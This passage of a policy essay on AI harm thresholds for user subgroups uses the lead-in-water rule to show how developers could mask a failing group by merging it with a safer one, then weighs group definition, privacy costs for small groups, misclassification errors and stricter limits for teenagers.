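In the lead rule, the regulator defines the high-risk groups and the utility chooses which homes to test. An AI developer would currently choose both its groups and its sample, and it could make a failing group pass by merging it with a safer one. Suppose that 3% of the 10,000 users who write in one language are above the limit. If the developer combines this group with 90,000 users who write in other languages, 0.5% of whom are above the limit, the share falls to 0.75%.

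More generally, let a be the percentage above the limit in the failing group and b the percentage in the group it joins. The merged group's 99th percentile is within the limit if the failing group makes up no more than this share of it:

(1 − b)/(a − b)

In the example this is 0.5/2.5, or 20%, so the failing group could be twice as large and still go unnoticed.

The new lead rule guards against this. A utility with enough high-risk sites can't include results from lower-risk ones when it calculates its 90th percentile for lead. A utility with too few may add lower-risk sites to reach the required number of results, but it must then use only the highest results, up to that number. Suppose a utility needs 60 results and has 40 from high-risk sites and 160 from others. The ordinary 90th percentile of all 200 would be the 21st-highest result. The new rule instead takes the 90th percentile of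 the highest 60, which is the seventh-highest result, and adding low-lead samples can't lower it.

A developer could treat small groups in the same way. If a group has too few users to test, the developer would add users from the most similar group and keep only the highest harm rates, up to the required sample size. This method is deliberately cautious, so some small groups would fail for lack of data.

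It would also help if outsiders named some of the groups. A regulator could publish a minimum list that developers could add to but not cut from. Surveys and community consultations, which the EU code suggests as ways to learn how models affect vulnerable people, could help identify groups the developer has overlooked. The list can't grow indefinitely, because every extra group needs its own sample and adds another chance for an acceptable model to fail.

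### Privacy and fairness

To set a limit for users with eating disorders, a developer has to know or guess who has one. That may mean keeping sensitive records about people who never agreed to a study. EU data protection law allows companies to process health data only on limited grounds. A safer approach is to recruit volunteers to share their histories and answer questions about themselves. But volunteers may differ from other users, and few people in a crisis are likely to sign up.

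Members of small groups also lose the most privacy. A sample of 2,000 people is 0.4% of a group of 500,000 but 40% of a group of 5,000. Members of the smaller group are therefore a hundred times as likely to have their conversations graded, even though the limit is meant to protect them.

Guessing who belongs to a group causes errors too. Suppose a service has 900,000 adults and 100,000 teenagers, and its software labels 5% of the adults as teenagers and misses 10% of the teenagers. The group labelled as teenagers then contains 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults. If the group fails and the developer restricts its access, a third of the people affected will be adults. The group may also pass when it should have failed. If 1.4% of the teenagers and 0.1% of the adults are above the limit, the share in the labelled group is 0.97%, because the mislabelled adults dilute it.

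Some groups may need more protection than a uniform limit gives them. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for vulnerable groups in places such as schools and hospitals. By the same reasoning, a developer might set a limit of 0.5% for teenagers and 1% for adults. But a stricter limit makes it more likely that teenagers will lose access to a model that helps most of them. Before restricting access, the developer should compare teenagers' harm rates under this model with their harm rates under the model they would use instead, which may be an older one with higher rates.
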